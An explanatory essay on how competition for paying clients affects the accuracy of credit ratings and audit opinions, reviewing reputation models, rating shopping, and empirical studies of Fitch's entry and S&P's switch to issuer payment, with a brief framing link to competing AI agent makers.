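# How competition for paying clients weakened the honesty of credit raters and auditors, and what it implies for AI agents

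## Why outsiders rely on judgements that someone else pays for

Credit rating agencies grade bonds by how likely the borrower is to repay. Audit firms examine companies' accounts and publish an opinion on them. The borrower usually pays for the rating and the company pays for the audit, while investors, regulators and the public rely on the results without paying for them. The party that pays wants a favourable judgement and can often take its business to a rival. Regulators and economists have therefore argued for decades over whether more competition among these firms makes their judgements more or less accurate. The dispute now extends to AI agents, programs that carry out tasks for a customer, because their makers also compete for paying customers and the agents' actions affect other people too.

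The *paying client* is the party that chooses and pays the intermediary. An *outsider* relies on the intermediary's judgement, or is affected by its conduct, but neither hires nor pays it.

### One rating and one audit

*Reputation and Competition in the Credit Ratings Market* (Baghai and Becker, 2016) uses a bond deal that the investment bank J.P. Morgan completed in May 2008 to show how such deals work. A trust in the bank's name held 79 mortgage loans on commercial properties and housing communities, and issued $1,166 million of bonds against them. The 26 bonds bear losses in a set order, so the lowest absorbs all it can before the next one up loses anything. Bonds of this kind are called structured securities, and the slices are called tranches. Moody's and Fitch, two of the three large rating agencies (the third is Standard & Poor's, or S&P), gave the top grade, AAA, to nine of the bonds,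 worth $994 million, or about 85% of the total. The trust was the paying client, the two agencies were the intermediaries, and any pension fund that bought a AAA tranche was an outsider with no say in who rated it.

The grades run from AAA through AA, A, BBB, BB and B down to D, which marks a borrower in default, one that has failed to pay interest or principal as promised. Plus and minus signs divide most of the letters further, and one step, say from A to A-minus, is called a notch. Moody's writes its grades slightly differently, but the steps match. The most important line runs between BBB-minus, the lowest "investment grade", and BB-plus, the highest grade of what traders call junk. Grades rank risk and do not correspond to fixed probabilities of default. One failed BBB bond therefore does not show that the agency misjudged it, since some BBB bonds should be expected to fail. Investors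 do need each grade to keep its meaning. Rating inflation occurs when ratings understate the risk of default compared with what the same grade meant before, or means elsewhere.

An audit opinion is less finely graded than a credit rating. In the usual "clean" opinion, the audit firm states that the accounts present the company's finances fairly, in all material respects, under the accounting rules. The firm can instead make an exception for some item, declare the accounts as a whole misleading, or decline to give an opinion. It can also add a warning that the company may not survive the coming year. Large listed companies in the United States also need an opinion on their internal controls, the procedures meant to catch errors and fraud before they reach the accounts. These opinions don't assess whether the shares are worth buying, and because auditors test samples, they don't guarantee that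 the accounts are accurate.

The energy company Enron hired and paid Arthur Andersen, then one of the five largest audit firms. Early in 2001 Andersen gave a clean opinion on Enron's accounts for 2000. In November Enron corrected its published results back to 1997 (a restatement), and in December it filed for bankruptcy. The outsiders were the shareholders, the lenders, and the employees who held Enron shares in their pension accounts.

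Outsiders rely on a judgement bought by the party being judged mostly because they would otherwise have to repeat the work themselves. *How did increased competition affect credit ratings?* (Becker and Milbourn, 2011) describes ratings as a way to place tens of thousands of securities on one familiar scale without every investor duplicating the analysis. Under the arrangement known as investor-pays, investors pay for the ratings themselves, but a letter grade is easy to pass on, and an investor who can get it from someone else has little reason to subscribe. Since the agencies changed over, around 1970, the dominant arrangement has been issuer-pays, in which the borrower pays the agency to rate its bonds and the agency publishes the rating for investors to use free. Becker and Milbourn note that the borrower wants a favourable rating because it directly lowers the cost of borrowing, and has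 no particular need for an accurate one.

### Demand that does not depend on accuracy

Outsiders sometimes rely on a verdict because rules require them to, whether or not they believe it. Banks, insurers and pension funds all operate under rules that refer to credit ratings. Insurers must hold more capital against lower-rated assets, and many pension funds and money market funds may hold only investment-grade bonds. Those funds cannot buy a bond rated BB-plus, one notch below the investment-grade minimum of BBB-minus, even if they all think the rating is wrong.

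Firms have less choice about buying audits than about buying ratings. Lee and Schantl (2018), in *Financial Reporting and Credit Ratings*, point out that a firm can publish its financial report without a rating but not without an auditor, and that firms that want ratings often buy several. A listed company that drops an auditor it is unhappy with must hire another.

The law has also restricted whose ratings count. In 1975 the American securities regulator, the SEC, created a category of recognised rating agencies, which other regulators and legislators then wrote into their own rules. Seven firms held the status at first. Mergers reduced them to three, and the SEC admitted no newcomer until 2003. *The Credit Ratings Game* (Bolton, Freixas and Shapiro, 2010) gives this history as the main reason for the industry's high concentration and very high profit margins. In 2006 Congress passed an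 act intended to increase the number of recognised agencies, and the Dodd-Frank Act of 2010 required federal agencies to remove references to ratings from their rules. But state insurance regulators and private investment mandates continued to use ratings.

Such rules also change what the outsider wants. A fund manager whose pay hardly depends on how the bonds perform may be content with any grade that allows the purchase. An insurer that holds less capital against a better-rated bond has a reason to prefer a generous grade, and the people who depend on the insurer's solvency are one step further removed from the rating.

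### What an intermediary stands to lose

The standard answer to the conflict of interest is reputation. In June 2007, Becker and Milbourn relate, an analyst at the bank Bear Stearns passed on S&P's claim that "reputation is more important than revenues". Whether it is depends on quantities that can go into one line. Honesty pays while

g < p · d^T · R / (1 − d)

On the left, g is the gain from giving a client a favourable verdict it does not deserve. On the right, R is the yearly rent, the profit above a normal return that the intermediary earns because people trust it. The discount factor d is today's value of one unit of money received a year from now, so R/(1 − d) is the value, at the time of discovery, of losing R that year and every year after. T is the number of years before a bad verdict comes to light, and d^T discounts the loss for that delay. The last factor, p, is the chance that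 the bad verdict comes to light at all.

The logic goes back to Klein and Leffler (1981), in *The Role of Market Forces in Assuring Contractual Performance*. They asked when a seller will deliver the promised quality if no court can enforce it. They found that the price must be far enough above cost that a seller who cheats loses more in future rents, when buyers stop coming back, than it gains now. This price is usually higher than perfect competition would produce, and the premium gives buyers something to take away if the seller cheats.

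The numbers below are illustrative and do not come from any market. They all use p = 0.3 and d = 0.9.

| Case | Rent R | Delay T | Gain g | Expected loss | Does honesty pay? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Few rivals | 10 | 5 | 12 | 17.7 | Yes |
| Entry halves the rent | 5 | 5 | 12 | 8.9 | No |
| Entry halves the rent, errors surface within a year | 5 | 1 | 12 | 13.5 | Yes |
| Few rivals, errors surface after nine years | 10 | 9 | 12 | 11.6 | No |
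| Entry halves both the rent and the gain | 5 | 5 | 6 | 8.9 | Yes |

The first two rows show how competition can weaken honesty. In the second row, new firms have bid down the rent, meaning the profits that made a good reputation worth keeping, though no firm has become greedier or less able. In this example, the rent can fall by about a third before honesty stops being the more profitable choice. The next two rows show why the same amount of entry could be harmless in one trade and ruinous in another. Restaurant customers can judge a meal by the end of the evening, but defaults are rare and may come years after the rating, so feedback on accuracy is, in Becker and Milbourn's description, slow and imprecise. Ratings therefore belong in the part of the table where a loss of rent does the most damage.

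The last row is a good objection. If rivals drive fees down, a single client's business is also worth less, so the temptation shrinks along with the penalty. Competition weakens honesty only if it cuts future rents by more than it cuts the present gain. That can happen, for instance when a client has a long run of later deals to give or withhold, but the inequality alone does not guarantee it.

A rating agency also differs from Klein and Leffler's seller in whom it cheats. Their seller cheats its own customers, who then leave. A rating agency that inflates a grade helps its customer, the issuer, and misleads investors, who were never its customers. Their distrust hurts the agency only indirectly, when they stop paying more for bonds with its good grades and issuers then see no point in buying those grades. Rules that refer to ratings weaken this penalty. Suppose half of an agency's rent comes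 from issuers who need the grade to satisfy a rule, whatever investors think of it. Discovery then puts only half of R at risk, which places the agency in the second row of the table even though no new rival has entered. (The restriction to recognised agencies works in the opposite direction, since it makes R larger.) At least one auditor has suffered the full penalty. Andersen did not survive Enron, and Bolton and colleagues cite its fall as a severe punishment of a certifier, adding that nothing similar had happened to the rating agencies after the crisis of 2007–08.

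### Shopping and catering

Clients can get a flattering verdict in two ways, and the difference matters for any remedy. In *shopping*, the client collects or predicts several judgements and uses the most favourable. In *catering*, the intermediary makes its own judgement more favourable to win or keep the client.

The rating process leaves room for both. Baghai and Becker describe how an issuer of commercial mortgage bonds privately shows a planned deal to several agencies months before the sale. Each agency gives a preliminary view, including how large a cushion of lower slices it would want beneath a slice to give it a particular grade. The issuer then decides which agencies to hire, and there is no public record of the ones it turned down. Brian Clarkson, then president of Moody's ratings business, conceded that "There is a lot of rating shopping that goes on", in a remark quoted by Bolton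 and colleagues.

Shopping inflates published ratings even if every agency is honest. Suppose each rater's grade is one notch too high, exactly right, or one notch too low, with equal chance and independently of the others. A single rater is right on average. If a client gets grades from two raters and publishes the better one, that grade is a notch too high in five cases out of nine and a notch too low in only one, so it averages 0.44 of a notch too high. The best of three averages 0.67 of a notch too high. An inspector who went through any one agency's files would find no bias.

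The size of this effect depends on how much raters disagree. If their errors were two notches instead of one, the higher of two ratings would be 0.89 notches too high. If raters always made the same mistake, issuers would gain nothing by shopping. Skreta and Veldkamp built a theory on this in 2009. Issuers had been paying for ratings since the 1970s without ratings drifting upwards, so payment by issuers could not by itself explain why inflation appeared when it did. In their theory, honest raters disagree more as securities become harder to assess, and shopping for ratings becomes worthwhile. The explanation is attractive because it doesn't require anyone to become less honest, but for the same reason it cannot account for an agency that bends its own method.

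An investor who knew that the issuer had asked two agencies for a rating could subtract 0.44 of a notch and be no worse off. But investors usually don't know how many agencies the issuer asked, and capital rules that refer to the published rating don't correct for this. Ratings shopping does harm because some investors take the published rating at face value and some rules require them to.

A company has one auditor at a time, so it cannot collect three opinions and publish the best, as it could with credit ratings. It has to dismiss its auditor or guess which firm would be more lenient, and researchers have to estimate what opinion another auditor would have given. Lee and Schantl summarise the accounting literature's two main worries about catering: an unfavourable opinion may cost the auditor the client and all the later fees, and an auditor that also sells the client other services has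 more to lose by annoying it. Since 2002, American law has limited the other services that auditors can sell to the companies they audit.

### When a second rater makes things worse

Bolton and colleagues put shopping, catering and reputation into one model. An investment is either good and never defaults, or bad and sometimes does, with even odds at the start. The game then runs as follows:

- Each agency posts its fee.
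- It studies the investment, receives a signal that is more often right than wrong, and proposes a rating of Good or Bad.
- The issuer sees the proposal and pays only if it wants the rating published. It never pays for a Bad.
- Investors decide whether to buy one unit or, if they think the investment is good, two. Some are "trusting" and believe any published rating. The rest are sophisticated and work out what the agency's incentives would lead it to publish.
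- If the investment defaults, investors learn whether the agency had ignored its own signal, and an agency caught doing so loses its future profits.

The last step gives reputation a lot of power to discipline agencies, and the three economists call it a somewhat extreme assumption. Even so, an agency inflates ratings whenever its fee exceeds the expected cost of being caught. Inflation is more likely when there are many trusting investors and when reputation is worth less, both conditions that the paper associates with booms. It is also more likely for issuers who bring repeat business or large deals.

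A second agency does not make catering worse in this model. A second Good rating adds less than the first, so competing agencies can charge less for one and are less tempted to give it undeservedly. The reputation at stake is probably smaller too. In a two-period version, where future profits arise within the model, these two effects cancel exactly, and agencies inflate ratings under the same condition whether there is one agency or two (last row of the table above).

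The damage comes from issuers shopping for the better rating. If each agency's signal is right 80% of the time, a single honest agency mistakenly rates a bad investment Good in 20% of cases. With two honest agencies, at least one makes that mistake in 36% of cases, and the issuer publishes that rating and withholds the other. Investors could have learned more from two ratings than from one, but the issuer controls which they see. In the model, total surplus is lower with two honest agencies than with one, and two agencies that both inflate their ratings do no better than one that does.

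As an exception, two agencies are better than one for some parameter values in the model, because the pair would rate honestly while a lone agency would inflate its ratings. This happens only when few investors are trusting, and it is more likely when the second rating adds little new information, which weakens the reason for having one. The general result also depends on there being enough trusting investors for some ratings shopping always to occur; if every investor were sophisticated, there would be none. The model also covers only two periods, which is a short time for studying reputation. According to the paper, the literature on ratings had no full treatment of competing agencies over an unlimited horizon.

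Lee and Schantl model a company that first publishes its accounts, possibly inflated, and then buys ratings. A single agency can charge a fee that takes the whole benefit of a good rating, which leaves the company no additional reason to inflate the accounts. Competing agencies charge less, so the company keeps more of the benefit and misreports more. Competition among agencies could therefore also make the accounts that auditors have to check less reliable, even with no change in the auditors' own market.

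### When rivalry disciplines

Other models, with different assumptions, reach the opposite conclusion. Lee and Schantl contrast their model with a 1999 one by Alessandro Lizzeri, in which clients pay for certification before they know the result, so they can't pay only for good news. In Lizzeri's model, a monopoly certifier reveals very little and keeps the whole surplus, whereas competing certifiers may reveal everything they know for a minimal fee. Bolton and colleagues similarly find that upfront fees remove a rating agency's motive to inflate ratings. Requiring publication of every rating an issuer has requested also removes explicit shopping for ratings, and both measures are needed for the best result. They also warn that an agency paid in advance may skimp on the analysis.

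The fullest argument that competition supports honesty comes from Hörner (2002), in *Reputation and Competition*. If a monopolist always worked hard, its customers would eventually become sure it was a good firm and blame the occasional bad result on luck. Bad results would then no longer hurt its reputation, and it would begin to slack, so lasting effort is not a stable outcome. Under competition, customers can go elsewhere, so even a firm they think is good must look better than its rivals to keep them. In the equilibria that Hörner studies, customers leave after a single bad experience, and the only firms still trading are those that have never had a bad result. A good firm therefore works hard every time to avoid losing its customers.

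Competition in this model also doesn't wipe out the rents that Klein and Leffler thought necessary. New firms charge little, and a firm's price rises as its clean record lengthens. Profits are zero over a firm's whole expected life, but an established firm still has a premium to lose. Entry need not push R to zero if customers can tell an old reputation from a new one and will pay more for the old one.

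The mechanism needs customers who experience the quality of what they buy, dislike it when it is poor, and can leave. Patients, diners and people who hire a plumber more or less fit this description. So do the customers in an earlier model that Bolton and colleagues mention from their own work, where banks advise the same people they sell to and competition unambiguously reduced overselling. A bond issuer can also leave, but an honest low grade is what makes it want to. The investor who suffers from a dishonest high grade has no contract to end, and may not learn of the error until a default years later. The threat of losing clients then affects the rater just as strongly as Hörner describes, but it pushes the rater to favour the issuer.

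## Corporate bond ratings: the switch to issuer payment and the growth of Fitch

In the United States, Moody's and S&P sold their ratings to bond investors until Moody's began charging issuers in 1970 and S&P did the same in July 1974. Becker and Milbourn quote the economist Lawrence White, who observed that the change coincided with "the spread of low-cost photo-copying", which threatened the agencies' income from investors by making it easier for subscribers to pass ratings on. Another explanation is that regulations limited which bonds some institutions could hold. Issuers needed ratings to sell bonds to those institutions, so the agencies could expect them to pay. The two explanations are compatible, but nobody has established how much each mattered.

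For the four years between the two switches, Moody's charged issuers while S&P still charged investors. Jiang, Stanford and Xie (2012), in *Does it matter who pays for bond ratings?*, used this difference in timing to compare the two agencies' grades for the same corporate bonds, issued between 1971 and 1978. Before S&P's switch, its grades were on average lower than Moody's. Afterwards they rose by an average of about a fifth of a rating category, which eliminated the difference. Jiang and colleagues estimate that this rise lowered the yield on a bond by roughly a tenth of a percentage point, saving the issuer $51,000 a year in 1974, or over $222,000 in 2010 dollars.

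This design separates the effect of who pays from the effect of a new competitor, because the same two agencies graded the bonds before and after July 1974. Moody's charged issuers throughout. If the bonds had become safer, or if both agencies had relaxed their standards, Moody's grades would have risen along with S&P's and the gap between them would have stayed the same. But when S&P switched from charging investors to charging issuers in 1974, it began competing with Moody's for fees from the same companies. The estimate therefore combines the effect of issuer payment with the effect of that competition.

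S&P's grades rose only for bonds likely to bring in higher fees and for bonds of lower credit quality, whose issuers had more to gain from a better grade. A general change in S&P's methods in 1974 would not easily explain that pattern.

But higher grades may also be more accurate. *The impact of issuer-pay on corporate bond rating properties* (2014) reports that once agencies charged issuers, they predicted default better and sooner relative to agencies paid by investors. Optimistic grades from issuer-paid agencies also tended to be followed by higher company profits. Becker and Milbourn note that agencies consider a company's non-public information only if the company pays them. Better information could explain why S&P's view of weaker borrowers changed most, though it explains less well why fees mattered. Jiang and colleagues measure S&P's grades against Moody's, so they show that S&P moved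 to Moody's level, which may or may not have been too generous. Payment by issuers did move S&P's grades in the issuers' favour, but it remains unclear whether investors ended up with worse information.

### Fitch becomes a third rater

Two decades later, Fitch became a serious competitor to Moody's and S&P, while issuers still paid for ratings. Fitch dates from 1913 but was much smaller than the other two until 1989, when new managers recapitalised it. It merged with IBCA, a specialist in rating financial institutions, in 1997 and bought two more agencies in 2000. In July 2005 the investment bank Lehman Brothers began counting Fitch's ratings when it sorted bonds into its investment-grade and junk indices. Lehman had previously used the lower of the Moody's and S&P grades, but now it used the middle of the three. A bond rated BBB-minus by one of the older agencies and BB-plus by the other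 could therefore enter the investment-grade index if Fitch rated it investment grade.

Becker and Milbourn measure competition in an industry by Fitch's share of the bond ratings that the three agencies issued there each year. They would have preferred shares of revenue, but the agencies don't publish those figures. Fitch issued fewer than one in ten ratings in the median industry in 1997 and about one in three by 2007. It grew much faster in some industries than in others, as these average shares from their data show.

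| Industry | Fitch's share, 1995–2000 | Fitch's share, 2001–2006 |
|---|---|---|
| Real estate | 17% | 42% |
| Construction | 8% | 28% |
| Finance and insurance | 30% | 36% |
| Utilities | 29% | 34% |
| Air, water, truck and pipeline transport | 12% | 15% |

Fitch grew at different rates in different industries, so researchers can test whether the grades from Moody's and S&P changed more in real estate than in transport. If Fitch had grown at the same pace everywhere, they could not have separated the effect of its growth from everything else that happened to American companies between 1995 and 2006.

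### Grades, yields and defaults

Becker and Milbourn first examine the level of the grades, which should rise where Fitch's share rises if competition makes agencies more attentive to issuers. Their regressions include industry fixed effects, which remove permanent differences between industries, such as utilities having safer finances than restaurants. Year fixed effects remove whatever affected all industries at once, such as a recession. The regressions therefore test whether grades rose more in industries where Fitch's share rose more.

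Firms' grades were modestly higher when Fitch's share was higher. A difference of 14 percentage points in its share (one standard deviation) went with grades 0.19 of a notch higher on average, equivalent to one firm in five moving up a notch. When Becker and Milbourn followed the same firms over time and held 18 accounting measures constant, the effect shrank to about one firm in nine and was significant only at the 10% level. In nearly 369,000 ratings of individual bonds, the effect was equivalent to one bond in 17 moving up a notch. The average grade fell slightly in these years, but grades held up better in industries where Fitch grew quickly.

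The effect was stronger for firms with more debt, which care more about the cost of borrowing. This comparison is more persuasive than the one above because it is between firms in the same industry and year. Something that raised ratings across a whole industry in 2003, for example, would not explain why indebted firms had higher ratings relative to other firms where Fitch was larger. Only something that helped indebted firms in particular, such as easy credit in that industry, could produce the same result.

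Bond prices provide another check, because bonds with better grades should trade at lower yields if grades carry information about repayment. Becker and Milbourn compared bond yields in more than 100,000 trades by insurance companies with the yields of government bonds of similar maturity. A grade one notch higher went with a lower yield, but the reduction was about a third smaller where Fitch's share was at the 75th percentile than where it was at the 25th. Investors seemed to learn less from the grades where the agencies faced more competition. Timing may explain some of this. If investors demanded little extra yield for risk in the years when Fitch was large, a notch would have made less difference to yields even if the grades had not changed.

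The most direct test of ratings is whether they predict default. Using S&P's grades and 186 defaults, Becker and Milbourn estimated how much more likely a speculative-grade firm was to default within three years than an investment-grade firm. It was 7.7 times as likely where Fitch had 13% of the ratings (the 25th percentile), 4.7 times at the median share, and 2.2 times where Fitch had 31% (the 75th percentile). The line between investment grade and speculative grade, on which many investment rules depend, separated safe from risky firms much less well where Fitch had a larger share.

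These ratios come from a regression without controls, and they overstate the case. Its coefficients imply that about 2.4% of speculative-grade firms defaulted where Fitch was small, against 0.3% of investment-grade firms. Where Fitch was large, the rates were about 1.0% and 0.5%. Rating inflation would explain the rise among investment-grade firms but not the fall among speculative-grade firms. An agency that lifts borderline firms out of junk adds risky firms to the upper group and takes the safest ones out of the lower group, so defaults should become more common in both. The fall is more likely due to timing, since Fitch's share was highest in the later years, after the wave of American defaults in 2001 and 2002 had passed. If the speculative-grade default rate had stayed at 2.4%, the ratio would have dropped from 7.7 to about 5.

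With controls for year, industry and the firms' accounts, going from the low to the high Fitch share still cuts the predictive power of grades by almost two-thirds. But the year controls only allow for more or fewer defaults in a given year. They don't allow for grades separating firms less sharply when very few firms default. Becker and Milbourn's most demanding version lets the predictive power of grades differ by year and by industry. The estimated effect of Fitch's share is then about half as large, and significant only at the 10% level. They point out that this version has to estimate 53 coefficients from fewer than 200 defaults. The effect still has the same direction, and so few defaults can't establish much more than that.

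### Whether Fitch's growth was the cause

All of these results are correlations, and Fitch chose where to expand. It might have grown fastest where S&P and Moody's were already generous, or where booming industries produced more bonds than the two could handle. Becker and Milbourn looked for signs of both. The other agencies graded the bonds that Fitch rated about 0.09 of a notch lower than similar bonds, so Fitch wasn't picking out the highly graded ones. Becker and Milbourn also compared Fitch's market share with five measures of borrowing and profitability, at five leads and lags. One of the 25 comparisons was significant at the 10% level, fewer than chance alone would usually produce. Accounting figures predicted defaults no worse in the industries where Fitch's share was high, so Fitch did not grow faster where default was hard to foresee.

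Ratings shopping is an unlikely explanation too. S&P and Moody's both have a policy of rating essentially all taxable corporate bonds sold to the public in the United States, whether or not the issuer pays. A company that dislikes its S&P grade can refuse to pay for it but can't keep it from being published. Adding a higher grade from Fitch doesn't raise the S&P grade, which is what Becker and Milbourn measured. If competition did raise those grades, the agencies must have changed their judgements. Becker and Milbourn think competition lowered the future profits that had made a good reputation worth protecting.

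Profits were growing, which is a difficulty for that explanation. Moody's revenue rose from $457 million in 1997 to $2,259 million in 2007. Becker and Milbourn reply that most of the growth came from structured securities, and that their argument only requires profits to be lower than they would have been without Fitch. They add that a temporary boom can encourage bad ratings, because the agency gains from them while fees are high and bears the penalty later, when fees are lower. That may be true, but a boom would have this effect even without a third agency.

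To deal with any remaining influence of grades on Fitch's growth, Becker and Milbourn also used an instrument, a substitute for Fitch's actual share that later events could not have affected. They took its share s in an industry in 1995 and drew a straight line from there to the median share in 2006, about 35%:

predicted share in year t = s + (0.353 − s) × (t − 1995) / 11

Fitch's share should rise by almost 3 percentage points a year in an industry where it began with 5%, and by about 1 point where it began with 25%. Because this forecast was made from 1995 data, nothing S&P did in 2003 could have changed it. Estimated this way, the effect on grades was larger than before in every version. It was statistically significant with firm effects included, but not with only industry and year effects.

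The new estimates are suspiciously large. With firm effects and accounting controls, the coefficient is about 11.8, against 0.8 without the instrument. Becker and Milbourn suggest that errors in measuring competition had hidden part of the effect, and they advise against reading much into the magnitudes. The large estimates could also come from how the instrument is built. For each industry, it is a straight line through time, steeper where Fitch started small. If grades in finance and utilities, where Fitch started large, were slowly falling relative to those in construction for reasons unrelated to rating agencies, that whole difference would appear in the estimate as an effect of Fitch.

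Bae, Kang and Wang (2015), in *Does Increased Competition Affect Credit Ratings?*, use the same measure of competition but find no relation between Fitch's market share and ratings once they control for unobservable industry effects. Vu, Alsakka and ap Gwilym (2021), in *Does competition improve sovereign credit rating quality?*, note that Bae and colleagues used similar data and also removed regulated firms.

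The disagreement is over how to allow for differences between industries. Becker and Milbourn's main regressions include industry fixed effects, but these remove only what stays the same about an industry, and its prospects, regulation and mix of firms all change over a decade. Regulated firms could matter because Fitch was strong early on in finance and utilities, where many firms are regulated. When Becker and Milbourn repeated their bond test without financial firms, they found a slightly larger effect, so banks and insurers alone cannot have produced it. That test still included utilities.

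Bae and colleagues weaken the claim that Fitch's growth raised grades. The original effect was already small and only marginally significant when Becker and Milbourn followed the same firms over time, and it should not carry much weight if a reasonable change of method makes it disappear. But Bae and colleagues report on the level of grades, and Becker and Milbourn also found that grades became less informative. The yield results and the comparison of indebted firms with others already control for changes that affect a whole industry in a given year, so an unobserved industry effect could explain them only if it affected firms within the industry differently. Failing to find an effect also doesn't establish that there is none, especially when the controls remove much of the variation in Fitch's share.

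A similar study of Canada adds to the evidence that competition can make ratings less reliable. According to Vu and colleagues, Bae et al. (2019) found that DBRS, a smaller Canadian agency, responded to losing market share to S&P by issuing corporate ratings that were more favourable and less informative.

### An entrant with stricter standards

Raymond McDaniel of Moody's told the SEC in 2002 that new entrants had historically tried to attract issuers with higher ratings. As an established agency, Moody's had an obvious interest in saying so, but Fitch did rate the same bonds about 0.2 of a notch higher than the other two agencies did.

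S&P, however, was stricter than the incumbent when it entered the market for insurer ratings. For decades A.M. Best had been the only agency that graded American insurers on their ability to pay claims. S&P entered in the late 1980s. It fully rated only 25 property and liability insurers in 1992, but by the end of the decade it rated more than 250. *Information Effect of Entry Into Credit Ratings Market* (Doherty, Kartasheva and Phillips, 2012) found that an insurer needed to be financially stronger to get a grade from S&P than to get a similar one from A.M. Best.

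Their theory explains why an insurer would pay for a rating from a stricter agency. A single agency does best by sorting companies into broad grades. Suppose its A grade covers insurers with anything from a 0.1% to a 0.5% chance of failing in a year. Customers who see only the A will assume that each insurer has about the average risk for that grade, so the safest ones can't charge more. An entrant can sell those insurers a second rating with a tougher standard, say a chance of failure below 0.2%. A lenient second rating would be worth nothing to them, because customers already know they have an A. The entrant finds clients near the top of each of the first agency's grades, including the low ones, and adds information that the first agency left out.

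Doherty and colleagues tested this in two ways. First, they used public accounts to estimate each insurer's chance of becoming insolvent within a year, and compared the insurers to which the two agencies gave similar grades. Second, they corrected statistically for the fact that insurers choose whether to seek a second rating, and found both that S&P applied a tougher standard and that higher-quality insurers came to it. They also report that A.M. Best disclosed more information after S&P arrived. Becker and Milbourn, who cite an earlier version of this work, note that it depends on a particular model of what each insurer's rating should have been.

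Insurers paid for these ratings themselves, so the entry of a new rater isn't necessarily harmful when the rated company pays. Insurers and bond issuers differ in how they can use a credible grade. Companies that buy insurance usually want a highly rated insurer, and many brokers won't recommend one that A.M. Best rates below A-minus, so a strong insurer gained by proving its strength to them. Drivers and homeowners care less about ratings, partly because state funds guarantee their policies, so a strict second rating should be worth less to the insurers that serve them. Bond issuers can also gain from standing out, but many of them need a grade above a regulatory threshold, and a generous rater is more useful for that than a strict one.

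Competition also appears to have made share analysts more honest, as Hong and Kacperczyk found in 2010, but Becker and Milbourn point out that the market for analysts' recommendations differs from the one for credit ratings. The institutional investors who use the recommendations pay for them indirectly. Analysts also make short-term predictions, whereas agencies first rate many corporate bonds ten or even twenty years before they mature.

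### Market share and strictness outside the United States

A study of Fitch's growth in one country can compare only a limited number of industries. Hung, Kraft and colleagues (2019), in *Market Power and Credit Rating Standards*, looked instead at S&P's ratings of 3,714 non-financial companies in 27 developed markets from 1994 to 2016. The ratings became much stricter. After allowing for companies' finances and economic conditions, the average grade had dropped by 2.6 notches in the United States by 2016 and by 4.3 notches elsewhere. Yet default rates fell in the United States and showed no significant change in the other markets.

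S&P became stricter as its market share grew. A regional share one standard deviation larger was followed by average grades that were 0.64 of a notch lower in the United States and 1.34 notches lower in the other markets. Hung and colleagues found a similar pattern at Moody's, where analysts start from a company's accounts and then adjust the grade for things the accounts don't show. Where Moody's had a larger share, analysts were more pessimistic in the adjustments that left the most room for judgement. This fits the idea that agencies with more to lose are more careful to avoid inflated grades.

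Strict ratings can also be wrong. If defaults damage an agency's reputation but excessive caution doesn't, the agency has a reason to lower all its ratings once issuers have few alternatives. Companies rated lower than expected from their finances later borrowed less and were more likely to withdraw their ratings. According to a summary of the later version of the study by HKUST, the Hong Kong university where two of the researchers work, the stricter ratings were timelier but produced more false warnings, and investors only partly corrected for the excess strictness. Bondholders may prefer this kind of error to inflated ratings, but it is worse for a sound company that can't borrow.

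In 2007 the American SEC recognised the Japan Credit Rating Agency (JCR), a local rival to S&P and Moody's, under the act Congress passed in 2006. This offered a test closer to an experiment, because the decision had nothing to do with how strictly S&P was grading Japanese firms. Hung and colleagues found that the global agencies then lost market share in Japan and became more generous to Japanese companies than to others in the Asia-Pacific region.

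The market shares support this account less well than the ratings do. According to HKUST, S&P's share in Japan peaked at 79% in 2004, three years before the recognition, and fell to 29% by 2018. JCR's share also fell after 2007, from about 70% to 60%. S&P did become more lenient as it lost market share, but JCR's new status can't have been the only cause of that loss.

The effect of a rival may also depend on who the rival is. Vu and colleagues studied ratings of 132 governments between 2000 and 2016. When Fitch's share in a region rose by one standard deviation, Moody's grades were later 1.6 notches higher and S&P's were 1 notch higher, and the effect was stronger among governments that paid for their ratings. These effects are many times larger than those Becker and Milbourn found for companies. However, they show only that the grades were higher, and the higher grades could have been correct.

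DBRS had the opposite effect. As its share of government ratings grew, the three larger agencies became stricter, even though DBRS's grades were about 0.3 of a notch higher than theirs. It had entered government ratings later and mostly covered highly rated countries that the other three already graded. At one point it was the only one of the four agencies that still rated Portugal as investment grade, which kept Portuguese bonds eligible for the European Central Bank's purchases. S&P became stricter with paying and non-paying governments alike, as one would expect if it was protecting its reputation with investors. Vu and colleagues suggest that the larger agencies matched Fitch's generosity because they saw it as a real competitor for clients, but preferred to make DBRS look unreliable.

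Restricting entry doesn't guarantee strict grades either. Behr and others (2018), cited by Vu and colleagues, found rating inflation after a government rule raised the barriers to new agencies. Regulating the agencies' conduct may have done more to keep grades strict. In the ratings of governments that Vu and colleagues studied, the link between rivals' market shares and grades weakened, most clearly at Moody's and S&P, after Europe and the United States began tightening their supervision of rating agencies in 2010.

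## Ratings of mortgage securities before 2008

Banks that sold mortgage bonds had more influence over the rating agencies than corporate borrowers had. A company or government that wants a better rating has to improve its finances or persuade the agency. A bank selling mortgage bonds could also restructure them until they earned the rating it wanted. Banks brought the agencies new deals many times a year, and they could leave out any agency whose terms they disliked.

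### From mortgages to AAA bonds

Suppose a bank buys 100 mortgages of $1 million each and sells three bonds against them. (These numbers are illustrative.)

| Slice | Size | Losses it bears |
|---|---|---|
| Top, rated AAA | $80 million | Anything above $20 million |
| Middle, rated BBB | $15 million | From $5 million to $20 million |
| Bottom, unrated | $5 million | The first $5 million |

The lower slices absorb losses of up to 20% of the pool before the top slice loses anything, a protection the trade calls subordination. If each defaulted loan loses half its value, more than 40 of the 100 borrowers have to default before the AAA bond loses a dollar. If each borrower has a 10% chance of defaulting and defaults are independent, the chance of more than 40 defaults is less than one in a trillion, so the bond is very safe even though the loans are fairly risky.

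But borrowers may all get into trouble together. Suppose the housing market turns bad one time in ten, and each borrower has a 55% chance of defaulting when it does and a 5% chance otherwise. Each loan's average chance of default is still 10%, but in the bad market about 55 loans default, the pool loses $27.5 million, and the AAA bond loses $7.5 million. The bond's chance of a loss has risen from practically nothing to about one in ten. An agency's estimate of how far defaults move together (their correlation) therefore matters as much as its estimate of each loan's risk.

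Banks then repackaged the slices into collateralised debt obligations (CDOs), which are structured securities backed by a pool of loans or other bonds. A bank could fill a CDO with the BBB slices of a hundred mortgage deals and sell most of it as AAA. In the example, the CDO looks safe because a good housing market damages only about 1% of those BBB slices, but a bad market wipes out nearly all of them at once, along with the CDO's AAA bond. *The Credit Rating Crisis*, by Benmelech and Dlugosz (2010), examined 534 CDOs of this general type from 2005–07 and found that, on average, about 70% of their assets were bonds backed by home loans and another 19% were slices of other CDOs.

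The agencies estimated a CDO's default probabilities from the ratings of the bonds inside it, so if those ratings were too high, the error carried over into the CDO's rating. According to a Moody's email from April 2007, the effect on CDO ratings would be significant if 15% of the underlying ratings were inflated.

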